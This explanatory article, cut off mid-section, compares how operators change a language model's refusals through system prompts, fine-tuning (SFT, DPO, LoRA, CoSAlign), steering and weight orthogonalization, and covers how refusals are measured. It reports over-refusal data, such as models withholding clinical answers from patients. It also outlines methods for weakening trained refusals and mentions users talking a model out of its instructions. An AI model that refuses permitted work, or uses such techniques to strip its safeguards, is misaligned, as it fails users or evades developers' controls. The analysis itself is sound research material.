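# Adjusting what a language model refuses in a particular deployment: system prompts, fine-tuning, steering vectors and weight orthogonalization compared

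## What it means to fit refusals to a deployment, and how to judge the result

A language model's developer trains it to refuse some requests. The model may refuse openly ("I can't help with that") or by deflecting, for example with general remarks that don't answer the question. The division between the requests a model answers and those it refuses is its refusal boundary. The developer sets this boundary for everyone who might use the model, but an operator, meaning an organisation that builds a product on the model, often wants a different one. The operator can change the boundary in four ways. It can write instructions in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave. It can train the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants. It can also add vectors to the model's internal activations while the model runs, or permanently edit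 the model's weights.

### Why one boundary does not suit every product

Whether a model should answer a request depends on who is likely to be asking. Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a request mean harm, answering one of them does harm H, and answering anyone else does good B. Answering is then the better policy when (1 − p)B exceeds pH. The wording of the request doesn't determine p, H or B. A developer has to guess p for the whole public, and if H is a death, it may reasonably refuse the request even though this turns away many honest users. A hospital whose staff log in with their own accounts has a much smaller p, and probably a larger B, for the same request.

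In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) put 22 clinical cases to language models twice, once in a patient's words and once as a consultation from a doctor. In one case, a patient who has taken alprazolam, a benzodiazepine tranquilliser, for three years has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asks how to taper off. Anthropic's model Claude Opus withheld a tapering schedule in all five graded replies to the patient, but gave one in all five replies to a psychiatrist whose patient was in the same situation. All five models that Gringras could compare left out more for patients than for doctors, by an average of 0.38 points on a 0-to-4 omission scale, or 0.22 when a second judge model did the scoring. The paired versions also differ in tone, wording and at least one clinical detail, so the gap can't all be attributed to the doctor's credential. Still, the models' answers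 changed with the framing, which is most of what a general model has to go on.

In an invented example, a hospital builds a pharmacy assistant for its own pharmacists on a general-purpose model. The pharmacists need to know at what dose a drug becomes toxic, how that threshold shifts in a patient with failing kidneys, and what an overdose looks like. A general model may decline such questions because people planning suicide or poisoning ask them too. The hospital also wants the assistant to decline anything unrelated to pharmacy, such as holiday plans or job applications, which a general model would readily help with. Target requests are those whose treatment the operator wants to change. Here they are the toxic-dose questions, which the assistant should answer rather than refuse, and the unrelated requests, which it should now refuse. All other requests are off-target, and their treatment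 should stay the same. These include ordinary questions about storage and interactions, which the model already answers, and plainly malicious requests, such as one for a poison that a post-mortem would miss, which it should go on declining.

Another medical product may need the reverse. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for poorly equipped clinics, blocks every question about what dose to give, as well as questions about lethal doses. Its small model usually gives a figure when a clinician asks for a newborn's dose, and a wrong figure is the most harmful output the system could give. B, as defined above, is small or negative when the model cannot get the number right.

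How often the developer's default refusals interfere with a deployment varies widely. In *HealMed* (2026), four proprietary models answered open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and the highest overall rate of explicit refusal was 0.44%. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Eighteen refused none, but Claude Opus 5 refused ten, including a psychiatrist's request for an evaluation note template. A psychiatric clinic would count refusing the template as over-refusal (or false refusal), which means declining a request that the deployment's policy allows. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions on six of eight biomedical benchmarks. The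 highest rate was on a test of naming rare diseases from a list of symptoms.

### Safety, ignorance, scope and filters

A model may decline a pharmacist's request for several different reasons. It may decline on safety grounds, because its training taught it to treat questions about lethal doses as dangerous. It may also decline for lack of knowledge. If the pharmacist asks for the maximum dose of a drug that does not exist, a good model replies that it has no information, and tuning should not remove that response. Or the request may lie outside the assistant's job, as when the pharmacist asks it to plan a holiday. Making a model answer only requests within a chosen task or subject is called scoping, and a scope refusal does not imply that the request is dangerous or that the model is unable to fulfil it.

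A separate filter may also have blocked the exchange. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from a refusal by the model itself, which the operator receives as ordinary text. When a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies) intervenes, the response carries the label "refusal" in a field that software can read. It still counts as a successful response, so a hospital that monitors only error rates will not notice it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the label usually comes with a policy category such as "bio", which beneficial work in the life sciences can also trigger.

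All ten of Claude Opus 5's refusals in the mental-health test were empty replies with this label, and so were Fable 5's 1,115 refusals on the rare-disease benchmark. On a specialist medical examination, Okonkwo and colleagues found 39 blocked replies that already contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that something other than the model stopped it while it was answering. Rewording the rare-disease prompt in neutral terms recovered only 104 of the 1,115 refused cases. The researchers could not establish the cause from outside. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) provided much of the explanation. The company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its products pass blocked requests to a less capable model. A retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%, but toxicology requests still went to the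 less capable model after the update.

For the pharmacy assistant, this may matter more than the choice among the four methods. Those methods change the model or what it reads, but a filter that the developer runs stays in place until the developer loosens it, as Anthropic does for some life-science customers whose credentials it has verified. So an operator should find out whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter before trying to change it.

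An operator can also build its own filter. *Aletheia*'s code checks the clinician's text before it reaches the model. It blocks the text only when it finds both a word that marks a request and a word that marks a hazard, so a note recording a dose already given will pass. The filter made no errors on 21 test inputs, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 13%. Retraining the model does not change how such a filter behaves, which is an advantage over a refusal that depends on the model following an instruction. However, a word list will fail on phrasings that nobody anticipated.

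### What happens inside the model

The four methods act at different points in the machinery, and a little of that machinery is enough to follow them. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update for every token position and adds it on:

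h(next) = h + update(h)

The running vector h at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other reply.

Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its update. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for a particular request, and the residual stream consists of activations. h is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of the text or of the coming reply. Moving h along such a direction can change what the model writes.

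Refusal has such directions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used them to ask whether models represent "I don't know" and "I won't say" in the same way. They assembled 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one template the user asks how to find the phone number of some target. The target may be fictional, so that the model cannot know the number, or real and sensitive, so that it should not help. Two control prompts keep the wording as close as possible but call for a normal answer. The researchers ran these through three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and alter), with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and through versions of the three that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal. At each layer they subtracted the residual stream of the control prompt from that of its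 refused twin, and averaged over the pairs:

d = mean[h(refused) − h(control)]

This yields one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals, and the two are largely aligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the model, a quarter to halfway through the layers. A simple classifier trained to separate refused prompts from controls on the safety pairs also sorted 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on the knowledge pairs sorted only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of refusal separate sharply only in the last layers, where the difference aligns with words like "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side and "presently" on the knowledge side. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing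 and then specifies the grounds.

Their behavioural results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Adding either direction to the residual stream generally made the further-trained models refuse more of the harmless control prompts, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. Training the models only to admit ignorance also changed how often they refused safe but alarming-looking prompts. The rate rose from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, but fell from 83% to 69% in Gemma.

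This result calls for caution because the researchers kept only those sets on which all six models refused both of the prompts they should refuse and answered both controls. This excluded the borderline requests that trouble operators. The researchers also didn't test how weakening refusal affects admissions of ignorance. But because the two share a direction, a hospital that suppresses refusal in general so that its assistant will discuss toxic doses may also get an assistant more willing to invent a dose for a drug it doesn't know.

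### The access each method requires

| Method | What the operator changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text in front of the conversation | The prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small set of weights added to them | A training service, or the weights |
| Steering vector | The activations, while the model runs | The software that runs the model |
| Weight orthogonalization | The weights, permanently | The weights |

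An operator that rents a model over the internet can always write a prompt. It can also fine-tune the model if the developer sells that service. The operator then supplies example requests with the desired replies, and the developer runs the training, keeps the weights and can inspect the examples. Steering requires intervening in the computation between layers, which ordinary rented access does not allow. Weight orthogonalization requires a copy of the weights that the operator can alter, because it edits the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component along a chosen direction of the residual stream.

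In practice, the choice of model often determines the choice of method. If the hospital wants the strongest proprietary model, it can use a system prompt and perhaps fine-tuning. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can use all four methods, as can anyone else who downloads that model.

### Four criteria and how to measure them

Reliability is the refusal rate on target requests, and the pharmacy assistant needs two such rates. The rate should be close to zero on toxic-dose questions and close to 100% on unrelated requests. An average of the two would be useless, because an assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on the unrelated requests. The test should include rephrasings of the requests the operator worked with, as well as subjects the operator never used. Near-identical inputs can get different responses. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 a set of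 rare-disease cases that included three patients with Marfan syndrome, and the model answered two and refused the third. The test also needs enough requests, because even if the assistant refuses none of 100 toxic-dose questions, the true refusal rate could still be about 3%.

Side effects are changes in anything the operator meant to leave alone. One is a change in the refusal rate on off-target requests, which needs checking in both directions, since a method may make the assistant refuse ordinary pharmacy questions or help a poisoner. The other is a change in ability, which benchmarks measure by the share of correct answers. Refusals count as incorrect, so they can look like a lack of knowledge. Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, while three other models scored between 94 and 96%. But it had refused 17.4% of the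 questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. The overall score is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those answered (0.826 × 0.966 ≈ 0.80). An operator should report these two factors separately and compare accuracy before and after on the questions that both versions answered, because a model that declines only the hard questions will otherwise seem to have improved.

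Reversibility depends on who can undo the change and how exactly they can undo it. An exact reversal restores the original model, so the same request under the same settings gives the same probabilities for every token. An inexact reversal requires new measurements of reliability and side effects. The operator can keep an untouched copy of the model, and so may be able to reverse a change that a third party who receives only the altered copy cannot.

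Ease of misuse depends on the access, skill and money a method requires, and on how easily the result can be shared. A prompt that weakens refusals works only where somebody installs it. Altered weights are a file, so everyone who copies it can use one person's work. The hospital has no wish to misuse its own assistant, so this criterion concerns other people, and operators are most likely to leave it out.

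### Counting refusals

Measuring reliability and side effects requires counting refusals, and the count depends heavily on the method. The simplest method is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an overview of safety testing for applications, describes two alternatives, a classifier trained to recognise refusals and a general language model that judges replies by following written instructions.

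Phrase matching misses refusals that don't use the listed phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared automatic methods with the labels two people gave to 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases was right 93.0% of the time when it flagged a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. It would have put the refusal rate at about 28%, compared with 47% from the human labels. A trained judge found 92.6% of the refusals. The gap was wider in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), where phrases caught 36% of refusals and a safety classifier caught 84%, though on only 50 replies. It looks smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of 450 replies and a classifier on 96.3%. But overall agreement also counts ordinary answers that were correctly left unflagged, so it can make a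 method that errs mainly on refusals look better than it is at finding them.

Some models hardly use the stock phrases, so a phrase list can miss their refusals. In the tests for *Refusal Steering* (2025), Chinese models responded to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, omitting information or substituting an official narrative. Phrase lists can also count answers as refusals, which is a particular problem in medicine. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice.

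Missed deflections are the worse problem for anyone who adjusts refusals. Suppose a change turns the pharmacy assistant's "I can't help with that" into three paragraphs on medication safety. Phrase matching would count this as a success, but the pharmacist would still have no dose. Son and colleagues used phrase matching to measure the effects of steering, so their results show only changes in explicit refusal.

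A judge model needs rules for replies that are neither clear refusals nor clear answers, and those rules can change the result as much as the method under test does. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 30.2% for a set of replies to biology prompts when only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% when partial and empty answers count too. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) followed written rules that classed deflections without substance and harmful answers stripped of usable details as refusals, and requests for clarification as ambiguous. By contrast, *HealMed* counted only explicit refusals that gave no substantive information, which helps to explain its very low refusal rates.

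Empty replies need a separate rule, because a phrase list can't detect them and they are not always refusals. In the Gringras study, a third of GPT-5.2's replies to doctors were empty, and nearly all of the model's empty replies had hit the length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives separate labels for replies that a classifier declined and replies that reached a length limit, so operators using Anthropic's service can tell them apart.

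A judge model may itself refuse to assess a sensitive exchange, so *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used phrase matching followed by human review. Even a judge that agrees with people may measure the wrong thing. Gringras's judge matched two physicians about as well as they matched each other, yet it gave a perfect score to 87% of the replies in which a more detailed evaluation had found a harmful omission. This happened because the scoring rules treated a refusal as nearly harmless if it directed the user to help elsewhere. Under those rules, a hospital's assistant would score well for referring a pharmacist's question to another pharmacist instead of answering it.

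## System prompts: stating the refusal policy in words

A system prompt requires less access to the model than any other method, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes. Operators usually try it first, and researchers comparing ways to scope a model use it as their baseline. For the pharmacy assistant, the prompt might state that the users are hospital pharmacists and that the assistant should answer questions about toxic doses and decline anything unrelated to pharmacy. Whether the model follows these instructions depends on how its developer trained it.

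### How the text reaches the model

When a pharmacist sends a question, the hospital's software joins the system prompt, any earlier messages and the new question, in that order, into one text with markers showing who wrote each part. The model splits this text into tokens and processes them as a single sequence. Each layer can use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, so the system prompt can influence every token of the reply. The model keeps no memory between messages, so the software sends the system prompt again each time.

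The system prompt has no channel of its own into the model. The model computes

P(next token | system prompt, conversation so far)

and the operator's rules are part of the text after the bar, alongside whatever the user has typed. Nothing in the architecture makes the rules binding. A model that has only learned to predict text might continue a list of rules with more rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, explains that a language model can continue any input, but that OpenAI has trained its own models further on conversations in which they play one participant, the assistant. A model obeys a system prompt because training of this kind rewarded replies that did.

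A model that follows ordinary instructions well may still often break a refusal policy written in its system prompt. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to refuse far less often. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and instruction following, hardly changed (from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10). But when they put a written safety policy in its system prompt, 24.1% of its replies were helpful answers that broke the policy, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary GPT-4o.

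### Whose instructions take precedence

The operator and the user may give conflicting instructions, and both arrive as text. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks each kind of instruction and trains the model to ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. This helps against users who try to rewrite the operator's policy, but it doesn't teach the model to apply that policy well. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which they believed OpenAI had trained this way. They measured how well it followed a safety policy. Adding the policy to the system prompt lowered the model's score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five worked examples as well lowered it to 0.222.

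OpenAI now publishes its ranking. It calls operators "developers", and it assigns every rule in the *Model Spec* to one of five levels:

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, by any message | No detailed steps for making biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI only | No erotica outside contexts such as science or art |
| Developer | The operator | The operator's own instructions, such as keeping to recipes |
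| User | The operator or the user, explicitly | No gratuitous insults |
| Guideline | The operator or the user, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

An operator can tighten refusals almost without limit. OpenAI allows this freedom because it expects operators who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. However, the rules on self-harm are at root level, so a system prompt can't override them. If someone using the pharmacy assistant writes that they want to die, the model should still direct them to help, even if the system prompt tells it to refuse unrelated requests.

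Loosening the refusal policy is more restricted. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, an operator tells the model that it is a library assistant that can output any book in full. The model should still decline to reproduce a book, because respect for copyright is a root rule. Most root rules cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the ranking. OpenAI says it adds such rules only where it thinks the whole range of operators and users needs them. The rest are defaults, which make the model more predictable, and operators can replace them.

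The *Model Spec* does not settle whether the model should answer the toxic-dose questions, so the hospital would have to test how it responds. A root rule forbids detailed, actionable steps for harming people. Where information also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts, without instructions or calculations that could increase the risk of harm. A drug's toxic threshold is a fact, but adjusting it for a patient with failing kidneys requires a calculation. The hospital cannot exempt its pharmacists from the rule, because the only exception is for transforming text that the user has supplied. It can tell the model who the users are, which bears on whether the calculation increases any risk.

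OpenAI has since revised the document. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. In its summary of the August 2026 revision, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to what operators may alter.

Anthropic puts more weight on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) consists mostly of considerations for Claude to weigh, because the company thinks Claude is capable enough to be trusted much as people trust experienced professionals. It also sets a few hard constraints on things Claude should never do, which no system prompt can override. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, which matters most when the stakes are very high, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI is warier of letting a model judge what is good.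 Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it wants its models to follow the ranking of instructions instead of pursuing that goal on their own.

The difference probably affects how an operator should write the prompt. A model that weighs considerations has more relevant information if the hospital explains that its pharmacists check prescriptions for overdoses than if it only orders the model to answer. Such a model's behavior is also harder to predict from the published document. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as described, so an operator should treat these documents as statements of intent and measure what the model does.

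### What an ordinary prompt can achieve

A small student experiment for a university course on AI safety tested whether a system prompt could replace safety training. It compared two models of about 8 billion parameters, both trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had much more.

The student wrote three system prompts: a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of specific rules. The student tested each model with no prompt and with every combination of the three, for a total of eight set-ups per model. Each evaluation used 500 prompts. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, supplied 400: 150 safe requests that sound alarming, 50 harder ones of the same kind, and 200 harmful requests. The other 100 were questions from MMLU-Pro,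 a test of knowledge and reasoning. The student ran each evaluation three times with fresh samples.

Every system prompt greatly increased the first model's refusals of harmful requests. With some prompts, it came within 5% of RealSafe's rate while refusing about half as many hard safe requests and between a fifth and a tenth as many other safe requests. RealSafe refused 98 to 100% of the hard safe requests, so the prompted model struck the better balance on these tests. Detailed prompts had no clear advantage over short ones, although the shortest style made the first model refuse more safe requests than the other styles did. The shortest style also gave both models their highest accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The two models' accuracies can't be compared, because a limit on reply length often cut the first model off before it answered.

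The evidence has other weaknesses. The two models were built on different base models (Qwen and Llama), so safety training was not the only difference between them, and the over-refusal rates varied a lot from run to run. The prompts also expressed general caution, whereas an operator's policy allows some things and forbids others. When the student tried the same prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals of both safe and harmful requests rose.

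RealSafe's result may be the most relevant to the pharmacy assistant. The prompts made much less difference to how often RealSafe refused safe requests. None of them was designed to reduce over-refusal, so a better prompt might have done more, but the result suggests that a few general sentences can't easily remove caution that a developer has firmly trained into a model.

### Training a model to follow safety policies

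To make the system prompt work better, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to obey policies written in it. They call such a policy a safety configuration, and it describes in plain language what the model may and may not produce. One they wrote for a game developer allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Once the model has learned to follow configurations in general, an operator can change the policy by editing the text, with no further training.

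Their training method, CoSAlign, needs examples in which the right reply depends on the policy. They began with about 40,000 prompts, some risky and some safe, and sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation. A configuration could allow any subset of the eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten templates turned each combination into ordinary language. They paired every prompt with four configurations, so the same request appeared under policies that allowed it and policies that didn't. One configuration allowed no risks, one allowed some of the risks in the prompt, one allowed all of them, and one overlapped with them only partly or not at all.

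The researchers then generated several replies to each pair and had a language model judge them. A reply received a small penalty α for each kind of allowed risk it contained, a large penalty β for each kind of disallowed risk, and a medium penalty γ if it failed to address the request, with

α < γ < β

Suppose a request can only be answered with violent content. If the policy allows violence, answering gets a penalty of α and refusing gets a larger penalty, γ, so the answer is better. If the policy forbids violence, the penalty for answering is β, which is larger than γ, so the refusal is better. The researchers used these scores to build 122,000 pairs of a better and a worse reply. They first trained the model to produce the better replies (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

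They gave each reply a helpfulness value h between 0 and 1, and a value f of 1 if it followed the policy or −1 if it didn't. The overall score is the average of h × f. A refusal has h = 0, so it adds nothing to the score, whether or not it was correct.

This makes the score hard to use alone. Suppose a test of the pharmacy assistant has 50 toxic-dose questions and 50 unrelated requests, and every answer it gives is fully helpful. An assistant that answers 45 of the toxic-dose questions and wrongly helps with five of the unrelated requests scores (45 − 5)/100 = 0.40, while a perfect assistant would score 0.50. An assistant that answers only 40 of the toxic-dose questions and refuses every unrelated request also scores 0.40, even though it needs a looser policy and the first needs a tighter one.

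Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how often replies were helpful and kept to the policy, and how often they were helpful but broke it. Three of the eight configurations in their main test involved kinds of risk that they had left out of training. These are the closest to an operator's situation, since its policy will rarely match one from the training data. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results on them:

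| Method | Score | Helpful, kept to policy | Helpful, broke policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the system prompt | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Policy and five examples | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, SFT only | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Without special training, the model mostly ignored permission to answer. It refused to consider why all the victims in a case were male students of colour, even though the configuration, written for a public prosecutor, allowed discussion of bias. CoSAlign nearly tripled the share of helpful replies within the policy, but violations also increased. The preference stage was important because SFT alone was better at teaching the model to be helpful than at teaching it to stay within the policy. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on familiar kinds of risk. The researchers could apply only SFT to it, and its violations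 rose from 0.8% to 13.3%.

They also had the trained Llama model check its own replies and replace any apparent violation with a refusal. On the unfamiliar risks this halved the violations, to 4.0%, but helpful replies within the policy fell to 36.6%.

A smaller test used five realistic policies written by specialists, with 40 requests for each, and people judged the replies. The trained model gave helpful replies within the policy to 77.0% of requests and broke the policy in 8.0%. The best prompted model gave such replies to 64.5% and broke the policy in 23.5%. Violations were most frequent on requests that mixed allowed and forbidden content, but only 21 of the 200 requests did so. Training slightly reduced general ability, as the average score over four benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 74.3.

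All these models date from 2024, so the size of the gain may be different for current ones. The method also gives whoever writes the system prompt more control, including the ability to loosen refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that the model's provider review every configuration and never let end users write one.

### Setting how strictly the model follows an instruction

A model may also follow a policy too loosely or too strictly. *DIAL* (2026) illustrates this with a company rule against investment advice. A model that follows the rule weakly still tells the user to buy a stock, while one that follows it very strictly says only that it can't pick stocks. The operator may want something in between, such as general remarks about goals and risk. Specifying the degree of strictness in words is unreliable. When the researchers told a model how strongly to follow an instruction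 on a scale from 0 to 2, they did not get fine control.

Their alternative starts from two predictions of the next token, one made with the instruction in the prompt and one made without it. A number α sets how to combine them:

P_α ∝ P(without)^(1 − α) × P(with)^α

At α = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted model. The instruction has less influence than in ordinary prompting when α is below 1, and more when α is above 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the one that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. Its probability is then about 0.38 at α = 0.5 and 0.9 at α = 2.

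Combining predictions this way requires running the model twice per token. The researchers therefore trained an adapter, a small added network, to imitate the combined predictions in a single run, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. During training, the model with the adapter generated replies at many values of α between 0.5 and 2, and the researchers adjusted the adapter to bring its predictions closer to the combined ones. Training required only instructions and requests, with no example replies or judge.

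The adapter reads the instruction separately and edits the residual stream h at one layer:

h′ = h + max(0, τ(α) − u·h) u

Here u is a direction that the adapter computes at each token from the instruction and the recent text, and τ(α) is a threshold that depends on the chosen strictness. If h already lies far enough along u, this step does not change it. A further step adjusts the length of the result. The edit resembles a steering vector, but the adapter can take a new instruction as text, whereas an ordinary steering vector must be made separately for each behaviour. Operators who rent a model cannot use the adapter because it works inside the model.

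The researchers tested how well the adapter controls style. On Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, the score for expressing a requested concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2, compared with 1.29 for prompting alone. For personas such as "be humorous", scored out of 100, the adapter reached 76.4 at α = 1 and 91.4 at α = 2, compared with 92.5 for prompting. The adapter kept 96 to 99% of the model's normal speed, while running the model twice kept 41 to 86%.

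For instructions that a program can check, such as replying in a set format, Gemma satisfied all of them in 53.8% of test prompts with the adapter alone at α = 2, compared with 72.8% with an ordinary prompt. Using both at α = 1 raised this to 76.9%, and the combination beat prompting alone on five of the six models tested. With the combination, raising α from 0.5 to 2 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 78.0% to 71.2%, below the 73.6% it reached with a prompt alone.

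*DIAL* did not test refusals. A refusal policy is more like a checkable instruction than a style, since a reply either states the toxic dose or doesn't. A smooth scale could also do harm if it made the assistant vaguer without improving its decisions. The method looks more promising for adjusting the tone and detail of an answer than for choosing between answering and refusing.

### Where written policies come under strain

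A model has to fill the gaps in a vague policy, and it can do this sensibly. In an example from OpenAI, the system prompt says only that the assistant provides recipes and culinary advice, and the model should infer that sports news is off-topic. The pharmacy assistant gets harder questions, such as one about a pet's medicine or the antidote to a nerve agent. A prompt that says only "help our pharmacists with medicines" leaves both to the model's defaults, and the hospital wrote a policy because of those defaults. The hospital would do better to name the doubtful subjects and say how to treat each one. It should also cover mixed requests, on which even the specially trained model did worst.

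As a conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text, and *DIAL* cites earlier evidence that an instruction given once tends to lose its effect. Its adapter acts at every token and so may lose less of its effect, though the researchers trained it only on single replies. For an operator that rents a model, repeating the instruction is simpler. OpenAI's service lets operators add instructions anywhere in a conversation, so the hospital's software could repeat the policy every few messages. Either way, the hospital should measure refusal rates late in long conversations as well as on first questions, because a test of single questions would miss any fading.

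Users may also argue with the policy. OpenAI wants its models to disregard a user's commands, moral appeals and clever reasoning about how higher-ranking instructions apply. For example, if an operator sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, it should keep doing so when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. Users can still sometimes talk a model out of its instructions. But some objections are right, and a model trained not to debate its instructions may reject those too. A pharmacist may correctly point out that a question about a dog's medicine is a pharmacy question, and the model may still decline to answer. The hospital can find such cases by reading disputed refusals, and then amend the prompt.

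A claim of professional status is harder to handle because the model cannot check it. Gringras's clinical cases suggested that models tend to tell apparent doctors more than they tell patients. But anyone can type "I am a pharmacist", so on a public website the sentence does little to lower p, the share of askers who mean harm. OpenAI accepts some of this risk. Its models should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and should not question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI deals with deception by users partly through its usage policies, which allow it to act against their accounts.

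The hospital can vouch for a user's profession more reliably than the user can, because it checks identities outside the model. Its login system can establish that someone is a pharmacist, and its software can then add that fact to the system prompt, where it carries the operator's authority. The model still cannot verify the statement, so the safety of its answer depends on the login check being right. If the hospital later opens the same assistant to patients and leaves the sentence in place, the model will treat them all as pharmacists.

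## Targeted fine-tuning: training a different refusal boundary

Fine-tuning builds the operator's policy into the model's weights, so the policy no longer depends on the model following instructions in its prompt. The hospital would collect example requests, pair each with the reply it wants, and train the pharmacy assistant to produce those replies. A few hundred examples can move the refusal boundary noticeably, but moving it only where the hospital wants is harder because training also changes how the model responds to similar requests.

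### How training changes the replies

Most projects start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a request x and a desired reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training software computes a loss:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token of the reply adds to the loss, and it adds more the less probable the model rated it, given the request and the reply so far. Tokens in the request don't count. If the first token of a desired refusal had a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61 to the loss, while at 0.9 it would add only 0.11. The software changes each trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more examples.

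SFT shows the model only good replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method (DPO) that CoSAlign uses as its second stage. For a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻ to the same request, its loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(P(y⁺|x) / P_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x) / P_ref(y⁻|x))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and P_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. In words, the loss falls when training raises the probability of the better reply, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of the worse one. For a toxic-dose question the better reply is the answer and the worse one is the refusal. For a holiday request it is the other way round.

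At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one. With β = 1, the loss drops to 0.22, so further changes can reduce it only a little. With β = 0.1, it drops only to 0.63, so training keeps moving the two probabilities apart. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that earlier preference training needed.

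The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the better reply becomes less likely, provided the worse reply's log-probability falls faster. This is one reason to run SFT first. In early tests for *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that DPO did not produce the refusal behaviour they wanted without a prior SFT stage.

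Either loss can train all the weights or only a small added set. The second option usually means a LoRA adapter, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The software freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that an input x produces

y = Wx + BAx

In Llama-3-8B, a matrix that maps the residual stream's 4,096 numbers to another 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, together they have 65,536 entries, or 1/256 as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training to a third. As *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, B normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the operator can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the weights as W + BA, so that it adds no computing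 time when the model runs.

### What the examples must contain

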